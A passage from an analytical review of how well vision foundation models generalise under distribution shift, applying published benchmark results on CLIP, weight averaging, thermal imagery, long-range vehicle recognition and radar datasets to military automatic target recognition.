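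In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tried to isolate the effect of train-test similarity by deleting the training images that most resembled the test images. They started with about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each drawing in the ImageNet-Sketch test set, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that. This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, and left LAION with no closer match to any test drawing than ImageNet has.

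A CLIP model retrained on the remaining data scored 44.8% on the drawings, down from 50.2% before the deletion. ImageNet-trained models with the same standard accuracy would score about 14%. Close matches therefore explained only about five points of CLIP's 36-point advantage, which seemed to be clear evidence of generalisation.

The deletion removed only pictures similar to the test images, though. If the test contained a drawing of a dog, the procedure removed similar drawings of dogs but left drawings of cats, cars and teapots, so the model could still learn what drawings look like in general. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found that at least 6.4% of the pictures in the most heavily pruned version of the 2023 collection were still renditions (drawings, paintings, clip art and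 the like).

In 2024 the team set out to remove all renditions from the training data. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand and trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions, with a threshold strict enough that 98% of the pictures it accepted in a validation test were photographs. This gave them 57 million photographs, on which they trained CLIP from scratch. They trained another model on a collection of the same size in which renditions had replaced 13 million of the photographs. On cleaned-up test sets, the photographs-only model classified 17.8% of renditions correctly and the mixed model 40.8%. On photographs they scored almost the same, 39.7% and 39.0% respectively.

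This is much stronger evidence for coverage. Some of what the photographs-only model learned transferred to drawings, but it did less than half as well as a model that had seen drawings in training. More photographs did not narrow the gap. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied the training set from 4 million to 57 million images, the photographs-only models kept scoring around 0.4 times as much on most rendition tests as models trained on equally large mixed samples. The largest set is about a seventh of the size of OpenAI's collection, so the conclusion for larger models is an extrapolation, although the ratio showed no sign of changing as the training sets grew.

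The photographs-only model had lost none of its effective robustness on ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, which all consist of photographs. The model may have generalised, or its 57 million training photographs may include plenty of odd angles and cluttered rooms. Nobody removed such photographs, which would be hard because "odd angle" is a much vaguer category than "drawing". The summer tank detector discussed earlier would probably benefit either way, since the web has many photographs of snow.

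Removing close matches to the test drawings lowered the score by about five points in the 2023 experiments, while removing the entire style lowered it by about 23 in the 2024 experiments. The test sets differed, so the comparison is rough, but together the results suggest that a model may be able to combine a familiar object with a familiar style even if it has seldom seen them together. Mayilvahanan and colleagues left this as an open question in 2023. If it can, a model that has seen many thermal images of trucks and many photographs of a launcher might recognise the launcher in a thermal image. In the 2024 experiments, a model trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score on renditions.

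### How often a thing appears in the training data

Besides styles such as renditions, a military user has to worry about objects that are rare in any style. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, including species, dishes, aircraft models and activities. They counted how often each concept appeared in five web training sets and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. They counted a picture only if its caption named the concept and an image-tagging program also detected it in the image.

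Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training pictures)

Each additional b points thus requires ten times as many pictures of the thing in question. The figures below are average zero-shot accuracies for two of the CLIP models, a small one trained on 3 million captioned pictures and a larger one trained on 400 million.

| Training pictures of the concept | Small model, 3 million pictures | Larger model, 400 million pictures |
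|---|---|---|
| None found | 5% | 60% |
| 1–10 | 14% | 59% |
| 10–100 | 20% | 62% |
| 100–1,000 | 33% | 68% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 44% | 77% |

The larger model's accuracy rises by 14 points when the number of pictures goes from tens to thousands. That is a small gain for a hundredfold increase, and Udandarao and colleagues conclude that such models do not really generalise to new concepts.

The top row suggests that conclusion is too strong. The larger model was right 60% of the time on concepts for which the count found no training pictures, slightly more often than on concepts with one to ten. Some of these pictures probably exist, since Udandarao and colleagues acknowledge that the count is noisy and can miss them. But a model can also find the right answer in other ways, such as by recognising the wrong options and ruling them out. The larger model also scores far higher than the small one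 in every row, though it has more capacity and the rows do not contain the same concepts for both. Broad training apparently helps with rare concepts even when it includes few pictures of them.

The study also found only a correlation, and rare concepts may be harder to recognize for other reasons. The wormsnake, one of the rare concepts, looks a lot like other small snakes. The researchers checked one alternative explanation, similarity between training and test pictures, by removing the 50 million web pictures most similar to the tests and retraining. Accuracy fell substantially, but a concept's frequency still predicted it. The pattern also held in a model trained only on synthetic pictures and captions with a different mix of concepts.

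To test rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues gathered 130,000 pictures of the 290 least frequent concepts and scored 40 CLIP models on them. A mid-sized model trained on 400 million pictures scored 60% on ImageNet and 33% on the rare set. The best model scored 83% on ImageNet and 72% on the rare set. The gap narrows as models improve, so the 2021 version of CLIP is not the limit of the method. The choice of training data also matters. Two models with the same design, one trained on OpenAI's collection and the other on the public DataComp collection, scored 76% and 79% on ImageNet but 45% and 63% on the rare set.

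Collecting data from the web again is unlikely to help much with a particular rare object. More than two thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the training sets relative to the sets' size, and largely the same concepts were common or rare in each one, even though different teams had assembled the sets in different ways.

### What fine-tuning takes away

CLIP achieved its high scores under distribution shift when used zero-shot, without fine-tuning. An army would almost certainly want to fine-tune the model on its own images, which can remove much of the robustness advantage.

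OpenAI's researchers tried the mildest form of adaptation, leaving CLIP's own weights unchanged and fitting a simple classifier on top with ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which they equated to about three years of progress in the field, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy clearly improved only on ImageNetV2, the shifted set most like the original.

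A likely reason is that any training set contains patterns that hold only inside it, such as the dry roads in the summer tank video. A zero-shot model has not trained on ImageNet, so it cannot exploit the patterns peculiar to that dataset, but fine-tuning on ImageNet allows it to. The researchers offered this as a possibility and said they had no confident answer.

Wortsman and colleagues measured the cost when fine-tuning changes all the weights, and found a remarkably simple way to reduce it. They took the original weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁ and averaged them, number by number:

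θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

With α = 0.5, the new model is halfway between the two. It is a single network of the same size, so running it takes no extra compute. The results for the best CLIP model were as follows.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| Fine-tuned, all weights | 86.2% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Average of the two, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% | 79.9% |

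The averaged model beats both of the models it combines on all three measures. One was fine-tuned from the other, and accuracy stays high at every mix of their weights, whereas averaging two unrelated networks normally produces one that is no better than chance. The two models also make different mistakes, and each tends to be more confident on the kind of images it classifies better. Averaging gained between 1.7 and 23.2 points over plain fine-tuning on six other shifts, including a geographic shift in satellite images.

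The averaging is even simpler for an army that uses LoRA. The fine-tuned matrix is W + BA, so the average is (1 − α)W + α(W + BA) = W + αBA. Engineers would only have to scale down the correction BA, and could do so separately for each theatre. Wortsman and colleagues tested image classification but not LoRA or object detection, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

They also ran the same fine-tuning with two learning rates (the learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step). The resulting models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. This should worry anyone who buys fine-tuned models, because a contractor who tests only on images like the training images could deliver the less robust model without knowing it. The engineers in the scenario from Simmons-Edler and colleagues face much the same problem when they keep tuning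 a system to raise its score in Europe.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies weight averaging to language models, combining weights from early and late in fine-tuning. The late version is more often right on its first attempt at a mathematics problem, the early version produces more varied attempts, and the average keeps much of both strengths. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model also reached higher first-attempt accuracy with less data. The paper studies variety in answers rather than distribution shift, but its results suggest that the benefits of weight averaging are not limited to CLIP or to images.

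### Hospital scans as a test of pretraining on specialised sensors

An army deciding whether to adopt a foundation model needs to compare it with a model trained from scratch on the army's own data. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) measures effective robustness against a baseline of models trained from scratch. The largest recent comparison of this kind comes from radiology, which resembles military sensing in that the images look nothing like web photographs, experts have to label them, and equipment and procedures vary between sites.

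In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained two models on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources. The models learned by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled scans. To test robustness, the team fine-tuned the models on one dataset and tested them on another in seven settings. In four settings, the test scans came from medical centres held out of the fine-tuning data, and in the other three they came from a different dataset or country.

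The task was to outline an organ or a tumour. The Dice score measures the overlap between the model's outline A and the expert's outline B:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Scores range from 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect match. The better of the two pretrained models scored 84.4 on data like its fine-tuning data and 74.9 on the unfamiliar data, so it kept 88.8% of its performance. A model trained from scratch scored 70.4 on the unfamiliar data and kept 87.4% of its performance.

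The 4.5-point gain at unfamiliar sites is useful, but it is mostly a gain in general accuracy. The figures for training from scratch imply a score of about 80.5 on familiar data, and so a fall of about 10 points, against 9.5 for the pretrained model. The pretrained model also keeps a slightly larger share of its score, but this may be no more than better models usually achieve. On the ImageNet line, too, models with higher standard accuracy keep a larger share of it under shift. Harsy and colleagues did not fit such a line for their scans, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gain is effective robustness, but it can hardly be much.

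Pretraining did not always help even this much. Merlin, an earlier foundation model for CT scans, scored 70.5 on the unfamiliar data, about the same as training from scratch, and another, CURIA, scored 62.7. On the main outlining tests across 34 datasets, none of the earlier foundation models beat a well-configured standard system trained from scratch on each dataset.

The study supports the reply to the data objection somewhat better. With only ten labelled scans for training, pretraining improved the outlines by an average of three Dice points across six datasets. The kidney example from CSET also needed few labels, but it was not compared with an equivalent model trained from scratch. Harsy and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the gains come from the number of scans, their variety or how carefully they were selected. Before pretraining, they removed scans that duplicated any in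 the tests. This would not remove other scans from the same hospitals, so an "unseen" centre may not have been entirely new to the pretrained model.

Fine-tuning is probably the main reason the radiology gain was smaller than CLIP's 38-point surplus. The radiology comparison used models fine-tuned for the task, and OpenAI's researchers found that CLIP itself lost most of its effective robustness once they fitted a classifier to all of ImageNet's training data. An army that fine-tunes a foundation model on data from a specialised sensor should expect a gain closer to the radiology result than to CLIP's, unless averaging the weights preserves more of the original robustness.

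### Consequences for rare military objects

Pretraining should help most when the object and its surroundings are both common on the web, even if they rarely appear together, as with a well-known tank in snow. The benchmarks are a reason to expect a foundation model to do better in that case than the old Maven detectors, which were trained on images of deserts and few tanks. Defence researchers have since tested CLIP directly on military vehicles.

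A launcher that the enemy revealed last month is a much harder case. Suppose a training set like LAION's contains 50 captioned pictures of it. In Udandarao's study, the larger model averaged 62% on concepts with that many pictures, and reaching the 77% band would take thousands, more than any army can arrange for. The 62% may also be optimistic, since military users often need to tell variants of a vehicle apart, and the original CLIP was weak at doing this for aircraft.

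The army could instead label a few examples of its own. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, zero-shot CLIP matched a classifier fitted to about five labelled examples per category in the median test, but that number ranged from less than one to 184 across tests. A classifier fitted to a single example per category beat zero-shot CLIP in two tests, one of which was EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of land use. Web pretraining seems to help less, and a few local labels more, when images are taken from directly overhead.

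People still learn more from a first example than CLIP does. OpenAI's researchers asked five volunteers to identify breeds of cats and dogs, and their accuracy rose from 54% to 76% once they had seen one picture of each breed. CLIP started much higher, at 93.5%, but replacing its captions with a classifier fitted to a few pictures tended to make it less accurate, because the new classifier discarded what CLIP had learned to associate with the category's name. This matters little for dog breeds, but CLIP has no such knowledge of a launcher whose name has never appeared in a caption.

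The rendition experiments suggest how an army with a limited budget could prepare a model for an unfamiliar sensor. If models can combine a known object with a known style, thousands of thermal images of ordinary trucks, which the army can take at its own bases, may be more useful than a search for thermal images of the launcher. Mayilvahanan's results make this plausible for drawings, and testing it with thermal cameras would be cheap.

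Armies could also test how much of a current model's skill comes from the coverage of its training data. Outsiders cannot repeat the deletion experiments on a commercial model whose training data are secret, but most armed forces own some equipment that has never appeared in public. They could photograph this equipment and well-known vehicles of similar size and shape, in a few seasons and from a few angles, and compare the model's scores on the two groups.

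## Tests on photographs and thermal images of military vehicles

The ImageNet results give some reason to expect that a foundation model will recognise a well-known vehicle in bad weather. TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research, has tested this on pictures of real military vehicles. For *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) collected about 50 public photographs for each of 18 classes, including the T-72 and T-90 tanks, the Leopard 2 and several self-propelled guns. They set aside 20 photographs per class for training and tuning, and tested nine CLIP-type models on the remaining 500 or so.

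To imitate bad conditions, a program painted grey over a fixed share of each picture, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. It drew snow as dots one to three pixels wide and rain as near-vertical streaks. Three other patterns hid larger patches: a curtain sliding in from the left, six vertical bars, and squares of a ten-by-ten grid.

### Zero-shot accuracy with and without snow

On the clean photographs, OpenAI's original CLIP models named 31% to 35% of the vehicles correctly without any labelled examples, where guessing would get about 6%. CLIPA, a later family trained on more pictures with a method that takes less compute, reached 55.6% to 68.5%. PE-Core, which improved the data and training further, reached 70.5% with 90 million weights in its image network, 81.0% with 320 million and 88.5% with 1.9 billion. Better pretraining mattered more than size, since the smallest PE-Core model beat a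 CLIPA model 20 times as large.

Van Woerden and colleagues summarise each model's performance in snow with a single score:

snow score = (1 / A₀) × (1 / 20) × Σ (Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁) / 2

Here Aᵢ is the accuracy at the i-th level of cover, A₀ is the accuracy on clean pictures, and the sum runs over the 20 steps from no cover to complete cover. The score is the average accuracy across all the levels, divided by clean accuracy. It measures the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps under cover, so a poor model can score well because it has little accuracy to lose. Multiplying the score by A₀ recovers the average accuracy, which matters more to somebody who has to identify a tank. The last column of the table gives this average for seven of the models.

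| Model, zero-shot | Clean accuracy | Snow score | Average accuracy across snow levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, convolutional network | 34.8% | 38.2% | 13% |
| Original CLIP, transformer | 34.8% | 60.0% | 21% |
| CLIPA, smallest | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30% |
| CLIPA, largest | 68.5% | 64.6% | 44% |
| PE-Core, smallest | 70.5% | 47.4% | 33% |
| PE-Core, middle | 81.0% | 60.4% | 49% |
| PE-Core, largest | 88.5% | 71.4% | 63% |

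The averages look low partly because they include levels at which hardly any of the vehicle is visible, but they are still useful for comparing models. The smallest PE-Core model beats the largest CLIPA model by two points on clean pictures but trails it by 11 in snow, so a buyer who tested only on clean pictures would choose the worse one for snow. Model size may not fully explain the difference, because the larger models also take in more detailed images.

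The two original CLIP models in the table were trained on the same 400 million pictures and have the same clean accuracy, but the transformer did much better in snow. Fang and colleagues had traced CLIP's robustness to its training pictures, but here the design of the network clearly mattered too. Van Woerden and colleagues explain that a convolutional network starts with small neighbourhoods of pixels, and scattered dots spoil many of them, while a transformer can relate distant parts of the picture from the start. All the models did better with the sliding curtain, which leaves whole sections of the vehicle untouched, than with snow or rain. Every model except the original CLIP transformer in the table also did better with the bars than with snow or rain.

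However, grey dots are a crude substitute for snow. Real snow also whitens the ground, settles on the vehicle and flattens the light, and Maven's models in Ukraine had to work under all of these conditions. In the ImageNet tests, results on artificially altered images also poorly predicted performance under natural shifts.

The test also lacks a narrow model for comparison, so it cannot show effective robustness. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a follow-up from TNO, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) provide a rough substitute. They fine-tuned an ordinary classifier to recognise dog breeds, then applied motion blur or one of four patterns from the vehicle test to each test picture, at strengths from 20% to 80%. The classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 38%, so it kept about 42% of its performance. The middle PE-Core model kept 72% on average in the vehicle test. The two tests use different subjects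 and weight the patterns differently, but the gap is in the direction that supporters of foundation models would predict.

### Adapting a model with 16 photographs per vehicle

Van Woerden and colleagues also adapted the smallest CLIPA model to the 18 classes, using 16 labelled photographs of each. In one version they trained only a classifier on top of the frozen model (a linear probe), and in the other they fine-tuned all the weights.

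| Version of CLIPA | Clean accuracy | Snow score | Average accuracy across snow levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Linear probe | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract describes the probe as a trade-off, in which clean accuracy rises and the snow score falls from 54% to 36%. That sounds like a heavy price, but most of the fall comes from dividing by a larger number. In absolute terms the probe's average accuracy in snow was the same as before. (The abstract gives the probe's clean accuracy as 88.0%, whereas the results give 84.0%. With the higher figure the average in snow would be about 32%, which changes little.)

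The average hides a loss in moderate snow. With 30% of the picture covered, the probe was right 43.1% of the time and the zero-shot model 49.1%, so the probe must have been ahead in light snow. An army that expects moderate snow would be better off with the zero-shot model. The probe was clearly better with larger obstructions such as the vertical bars, where its accuracy averaged 58%, against 40% for the zero-shot model.

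Fine-tuning all the weights was better still. The fine-tuned model had a lower snow score than the zero-shot model, but its accuracy was about as high or higher at every level of snow. In the ImageNet experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights lowered its accuracy under shift. One likely reason for the difference is that CLIP already scored 77% on ImageNet without adaptation, while CLIPA was initially poor at recognizing these vehicles and had much more room to improve. Van Woerden and colleagues did not try averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, which might have improved the result further.

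The 93.3% figure is the study's most important number for the data objection. The model learned to distinguish 18 military vehicles using 288 labelled training photographs, whereas the old rule of thumb would have required 90,000. This is similar to the kidney result. But the test photographs came from the same kinds of public source as the training photographs, so the result does not show that the labels would carry over to another theatre. The researchers also ran each evaluation only once, and with about 500 test pictures, a difference of two or three points could be due to chance.

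### Photographs the models may already have seen

Another difficulty is that the models may have been trained on TNO's public test photographs, along with captions that name the vehicle, because the companies and researchers who built the models collected training pictures from the web. Alblas and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

The test is still fair if a model saw other photographs of the T-72 in pretraining, because an army looking for T-72s can rely on that pretraining too. If the model saw the test photographs themselves, its score is too high. OpenAI found that copies of test images in the training data had little effect on CLIP's scores, but it checked other test sets, and van Woerden and colleagues do not report searching for copies of theirs. Copies would cast more doubt on the 88.5% than on the comparison between the three versions of CLIPA, because all three started from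 the same pretrained weights.

Part of the improvement from 35% to 88.5% may also be due to timing. OpenAI collected CLIP's training pictures before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which put a great many photographs of Soviet-designed vehicles on the web, where later models could learn from them. This would be a real gain in skill, but it would not extend to a vehicle that nobody has photographed yet, and all 18 classes in the test are well known.

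For a test closer to combat, Alblas and colleagues gave the middle PE-Core model 289 images of vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. It had no labelled examples and had to name each vehicle's function, such as armoured personnel carrier or military truck, which is easier than naming its type. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third, or about 78% overall.

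The first video was snowy, so this is some evidence that the model can cope with real snow. The 81% is not directly comparable with the 10% to 30% that Maven's algorithms scored in Ukraine in 2022, because Maven's software also had to find the vehicles, whereas PE-Core received crops that already contained one. Accuracy fell by about half on the second video, probably because the video was of low quality. Three videos are far too few to give an accuracy figure for Ukraine, and accuracy differed by 43 points between videos from the same war, so any single figure would probably be misleading.

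The study's main purpose was to test whether other models could diagnose such failures automatically. Software grouped similar test images, and GPT-5 mini described what each group had in common. This worked fairly well for dogs, identifying a group of blurred, cluttered pictures on which the classifier scored 71% instead of its usual 90%. For the Ukrainian vehicles, however, the groups mostly matched the three videos, and the description of the worst group did not mention the poor picture quality.

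TNO also has recordings that no public model can have been trained on. A European Defence Fund project called STORE filmed military and civilian vehicles at sites in France and Norway and has not released the video. Alblas and colleagues used 1,813 images cropped from the video to study the grouping method, but they scored the PE-Core classifier only on the Ukrainian videos. Scoring it on the STORE images too would be the obvious way to find out how much of its accuracy depends on pictures from the web.

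### Naming vehicles at one to five kilometres

Distance is a more common problem than snow, and a vehicle several kilometres away may fill only a few pixels. Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), at Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory, tested the effect of distance in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*. They used two models in sequence. A detector called YOLO-World, which accepts written descriptions of what to look for, received the word "vehicle" and drew boxes round whatever matched. A vision-language model such as GPT-4o, which can answer questions about pictures, then named the vehicle in each cropped box.

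The division makes sense because the two kinds of model have opposite weaknesses. The detector often drew a box in the right place around an unfamiliar vehicle but gave it the wrong label, or a confidence of only a few hundredths or thousandths. The vision-language models often identified the object correctly but could not locate it precisely. They could also reject boxes that contained no vehicle.

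For the distance test, the team used 2,595 images of eight vehicle classes from a database that the US Army's night-vision laboratory made for developers of target recognition software. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) dates the recordings to 2006 and describes vehicles driving in rough circles so that the camera recorded them from all sides. Such images are probably less common in web training data than museum and parade photographs, but they show a test range with no enemy trying to hide.

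The table gives the results when the models had no list of possible answers and had to describe the vehicle step by step before naming it.

| Model | 1,000 m | 2,000 m | 3,000–5,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 69% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 66% | 31% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65% | 64% | 28% |
| CogVLM (open model) | 63% | 58% | 19% |

A list of possible labels raised GPT-4o's score to 74% at 1,000 m but only to 36% at the longest distances.

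For comparison, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, tested a narrow model on infrared video from the same database. They trained a detector on about 8,000 labelled frames of four vehicles at 1.0 to 2.5 km. On other frames at those distances, it reached a mean average precision of 99.6% (the measure combines finding and classifying, and 100% is perfect). At 3.0 km it reached 37.7%. The 99.6% overstates the detector's accuracy, because the test frames came from the same one-minute videos as the training frames and must have looked almost identical. Even so, the drop at just half a kilometre beyond the training range is about as clear a case of brittleness as the public record contains.

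The small size of the vehicles cannot alone explain the loss. When Safdar and colleagues trained and tested the same design at 4.0 km, at night, it scored 99.4% on four classes, so images at that distance still contain much usable information. The same reasoning applies to GPT-4o's 34%, since the model had never learned to recognize a personnel carrier that appears as a smudge, and training might have taught it to.

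The two studies use different measures and different numbers of classes, so their scores are not directly comparable, but their results changed with distance in different ways. GPT-4o did equally well at 1,000 and 2,000 m with no labels from either distance. The narrow detector was far better at distances where it had labels but poor just beyond them. An army that knows the distances involved and can film the vehicles should still train a detector. For a vehicle too new to have labeled images, GPT-4o's approach may be the only one available.

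The Johns Hopkins scores should be discounted somewhat because of how the team marked the answers. When a model had no list to choose from, its answers often differed from the official labels, so the researchers took the word it used most often for each class and counted that word as correct. Under this rule, a model that called most BMP-2 personnel carriers "tank" would get credit for them, and could also get credit for calling a T-72 "tank". Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that such marking rules can inflate or understate accuracy enough to explain why studies comparing these models with ordinary classifiers disagree.

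### The rain and thermal results

Ranasinghe and colleagues also tested the models on 200 synthetic images of a desert, with and without simulated rain, and on thermal images. The thermal images show civilian road traffic, so they are not direct evidence about tanks. Without a list of labels or step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o scored 64.2% on the clear desert images, 61.2% in rain and 58.2% on the thermal images.

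These figures have a serious problem, which is that the losses are almost identical for every model. GPT-4o lost 3.0 points in rain and scored 6.0 points lower on the thermal images than on the clear synthetic ones. For all 13 models in the study, from GPT-4o down to the original CLIP, the loss in rain is between 2.9 and 3.1 points and the thermal gap between 5.9 and 6.1. Models that differ so much in ability should not all lose almost the same amount, especially on different sets of pictures. With 200 images, chance alone would typically move a score by about three points. The paper does not comment on the pattern, which could come from a mistake in marking or compiling the results.

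Until somebody repeats the tests, the rain and thermal scores cannot support a conclusion in either direction. The distance results also call for some caution. The gaps between scores at successive distances are not constant, but nine of the 13 models score 3.0 points higher at 1,000 m than on the clear desert images under the same plain prompting.

In one of the study's examples, GPT-4o labelled a tank in heavy simulated rain as a boat, citing the curved hull and the water around it. The model had used the surroundings to identify the object, which is usually sensible but is also how the tank detector in the old legend went wrong.

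### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the distance test with 2026 models. In the nearest equivalent, Barkley, George and Barati Farimani (2026) used the same two-stage design with newer open models small enough to run on a robot. The models identified vehicle types correctly 55% to 90% of the time and were even better at rejecting false detections, with up to 100% accuracy. But all 55 test videos came from the video game Battlefield 6, whose vehicles are clean, close and designed to look recognisable.

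There is better evidence of progress on thermal images. In *Right Answer, Wrong Heat*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 general-purpose models on 680 multiple-choice questions about 499 real infrared images. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86.2% correctly and GPT-5.5 82.8%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The smallest open models scored 54% to 58%. So models trained mostly on colour pictures can understand a good deal of a thermal image, and better models understand more.

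The questions are about general scenes, not military vehicles, and the easy ones raise the average. Across all 11 models, accuracy was 92% on identifying the type of scene, 69% on locating a target and 51% on counting objects. Locating and counting are much closer to what a military analyst does.

Huang and colleagues also checked the models' explanations for their answers. On average, 37% of the correct answers came with an inadequate explanation, often citing colour or texture, which a thermal image does not record. For the strongest models, the share was between 4% and 18%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the explanations, including their own, though their joint verdicts agreed well with a person's on a sample of 48. A model can explain a sound answer badly, but these results suggest that some answers rest on shapes and layouts familiar from ordinary photographs, which may be missing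 when the image shows a warm engine under a camouflage net.

Pretraining on ordinary photographs may be of little use to a narrow thermal detector. Safdar and colleagues got slightly worse results when they started training their detector from weights pretrained on ImageNet than when they started from random weights. This fits the expectation that pretraining on photographs helps less with unusual sensors. But they had thousands of labelled frames, and pretraining usually helps most when labels are few, so it could still help an army with 20 thermal images.

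Members of the Johns Hopkins group have since tried to add the missing thermal training to a pretrained model. In *Thermo-VL* (Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2026), they froze an existing vision-language model and trained an additional thermal component on pairs of colour and thermal images that match pixel for pixel. They report strong gains on difficult questions about thermal images. Because the original weights do not change, the model should keep its ability to interpret colour images. Training can also begin without thermal images of enemy equipment.

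### Finding the vehicles in the first place

A vision-language model can only name what the detector has found, and Ranasinghe and colleagues report no detection score. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) measured detection on the unreleased STORE recordings in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. They tested YOLO-World and seven other families of detector on 3,316 frames, with no training on military images. They made the task easier by putting all vehicles in one class and people in another.

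The detectors performed poorly. They were scored on average precision, which is high when a detector finds most objects and raises few false alarms. A box counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the one a person had drawn. The best detector scored 29.3% and YOLO-World 27.1%. On a stricter version of the measure, YOLO-World scored 55% on large objects and 8% on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. No detector reached 10% on small objects filmed from the air, the view most military drones have.

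These scores somewhat understate the detectors' practical value. Some boxes failed because they left out the gun barrel, but they would have satisfied an analyst. A vision-language model could also remove some of the false alarms. Most of the detectors had learned from a few hundred thousand labelled everyday pictures, far fewer than CLIP's 400 million, so the test covers general-purpose detectors more than large foundation models. YOLO-World is the closest to a large foundation model because it uses CLIP to interpret its written instructions.

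Larger models also struggle with aerial images. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested detectors that find objects from written descriptions. They performed tolerably on clean aerial images of single objects, but their performance fell sharply on crowded ones. Adding "aerial view of" to the description did not help. The proposed explanation is that models trained on ground-level images recognise a car by its wheels and side profile, which are invisible from directly overhead.

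Liezenga and colleagues tried to fix this by fine-tuning the detectors on civilian drone pictures of Chinese cities. One detector, RT-DETR, improved from 17.5% to 27.1% on the aerial recordings but fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on those filmed from the ground. The other detectors changed in the same way to varying degrees, and YOLO-World lost almost half its score at ground level. In effect, the fine-tuning shifted the range of conditions the detectors could handle instead of widening it. The aerial video all came from France and the ground video from snowy Norway, so location may explain part of the difference.

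Liezenga and colleagues conclude that a capable military detector still needs training on military data. Their results support this for small vehicles seen from the air, and also support the weak version of the theatre objection. But they trained no detector on the STORE recordings, so it is unknown whether such training would take fifty labelled frames or fifty thousand.

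## Tests on military radar images

Web pretraining should help least with synthetic aperture radar, since the web contains hardly any radar images. Armed forces value this sensor because it works at night and through cloud. In a radar image, a tank appears as a cluster of bright points where metal faces and corners reflect the pulse back to the antenna. If the tank turns or the aircraft flies higher, other surfaces reflect the pulse and the pattern changes. Echoes from nearby trees can overlap the vehicle's, and buildings can hide the vehicle in a radar shadow.

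Radar images are also full of a grain called speckle, which comes from echoes interfering with one another. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SARATR-X-v2*, write the brightness of a pixel as

x = s · n

where s is the true strength of the reflection and n is a random factor that averages 1. The variance of n is 1/L, where L is the number of separate looks that the radar averages into the image. With a single look, the random error is typically as large as the signal. This causes trouble for pretraining that has the model fill in hidden pixels. Even a model that predicts s perfectly has an average squared error of s²/L, so each training step includes a random push towards grain that would differ the next time the radar imaged the same scene.

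Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* that methods from ordinary computer vision do not always transfer to radar without adaptation. The field has also been short of data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of studies still relied on MSTAR, a US collection of images of ten military vehicles from the 1990s. Most of its public images show a vehicle in the centre of the frame, on grass, at the same location. Models now score about 99% on its standard test, but Liu, Li and colleagues warn that the backgrounds correlate with the vehicles. A model could therefore do well by recognising the patch of grass instead of the vehicle, much like the network in the tank legend.

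### A benchmark that changes one condition at a time

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They flew a drone-mounted radar around civilian cars, buses and trucks of 40 types in a city, a factory and woodland, and on sandstone and bare soil. Eight people spent six months collecting the data, and 14 labellers and two inspectors spent about four more months annotating them. The dataset has 194,324 images, about 97,000 in each of two coordinate systems. Because the vehicles are all civilian, the benchmark cannot measure how well a model recognises tanks, but the radar physics is the same and many of the types look alike.

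The matched test uses a random 70% of the images for training and the other 30% for testing. Five further tests each change one condition. One trains on images that show the vehicle from a 60-degree range of directions and tests on images from the other 300 degrees. Another trains on sandstone and bare soil and tests in the city, factory and woodland. The other three change how steeply the radar looks down, its frequency band, or its polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves). Changing one condition at a time can separate effects that the Air Force's missile test mixed together.

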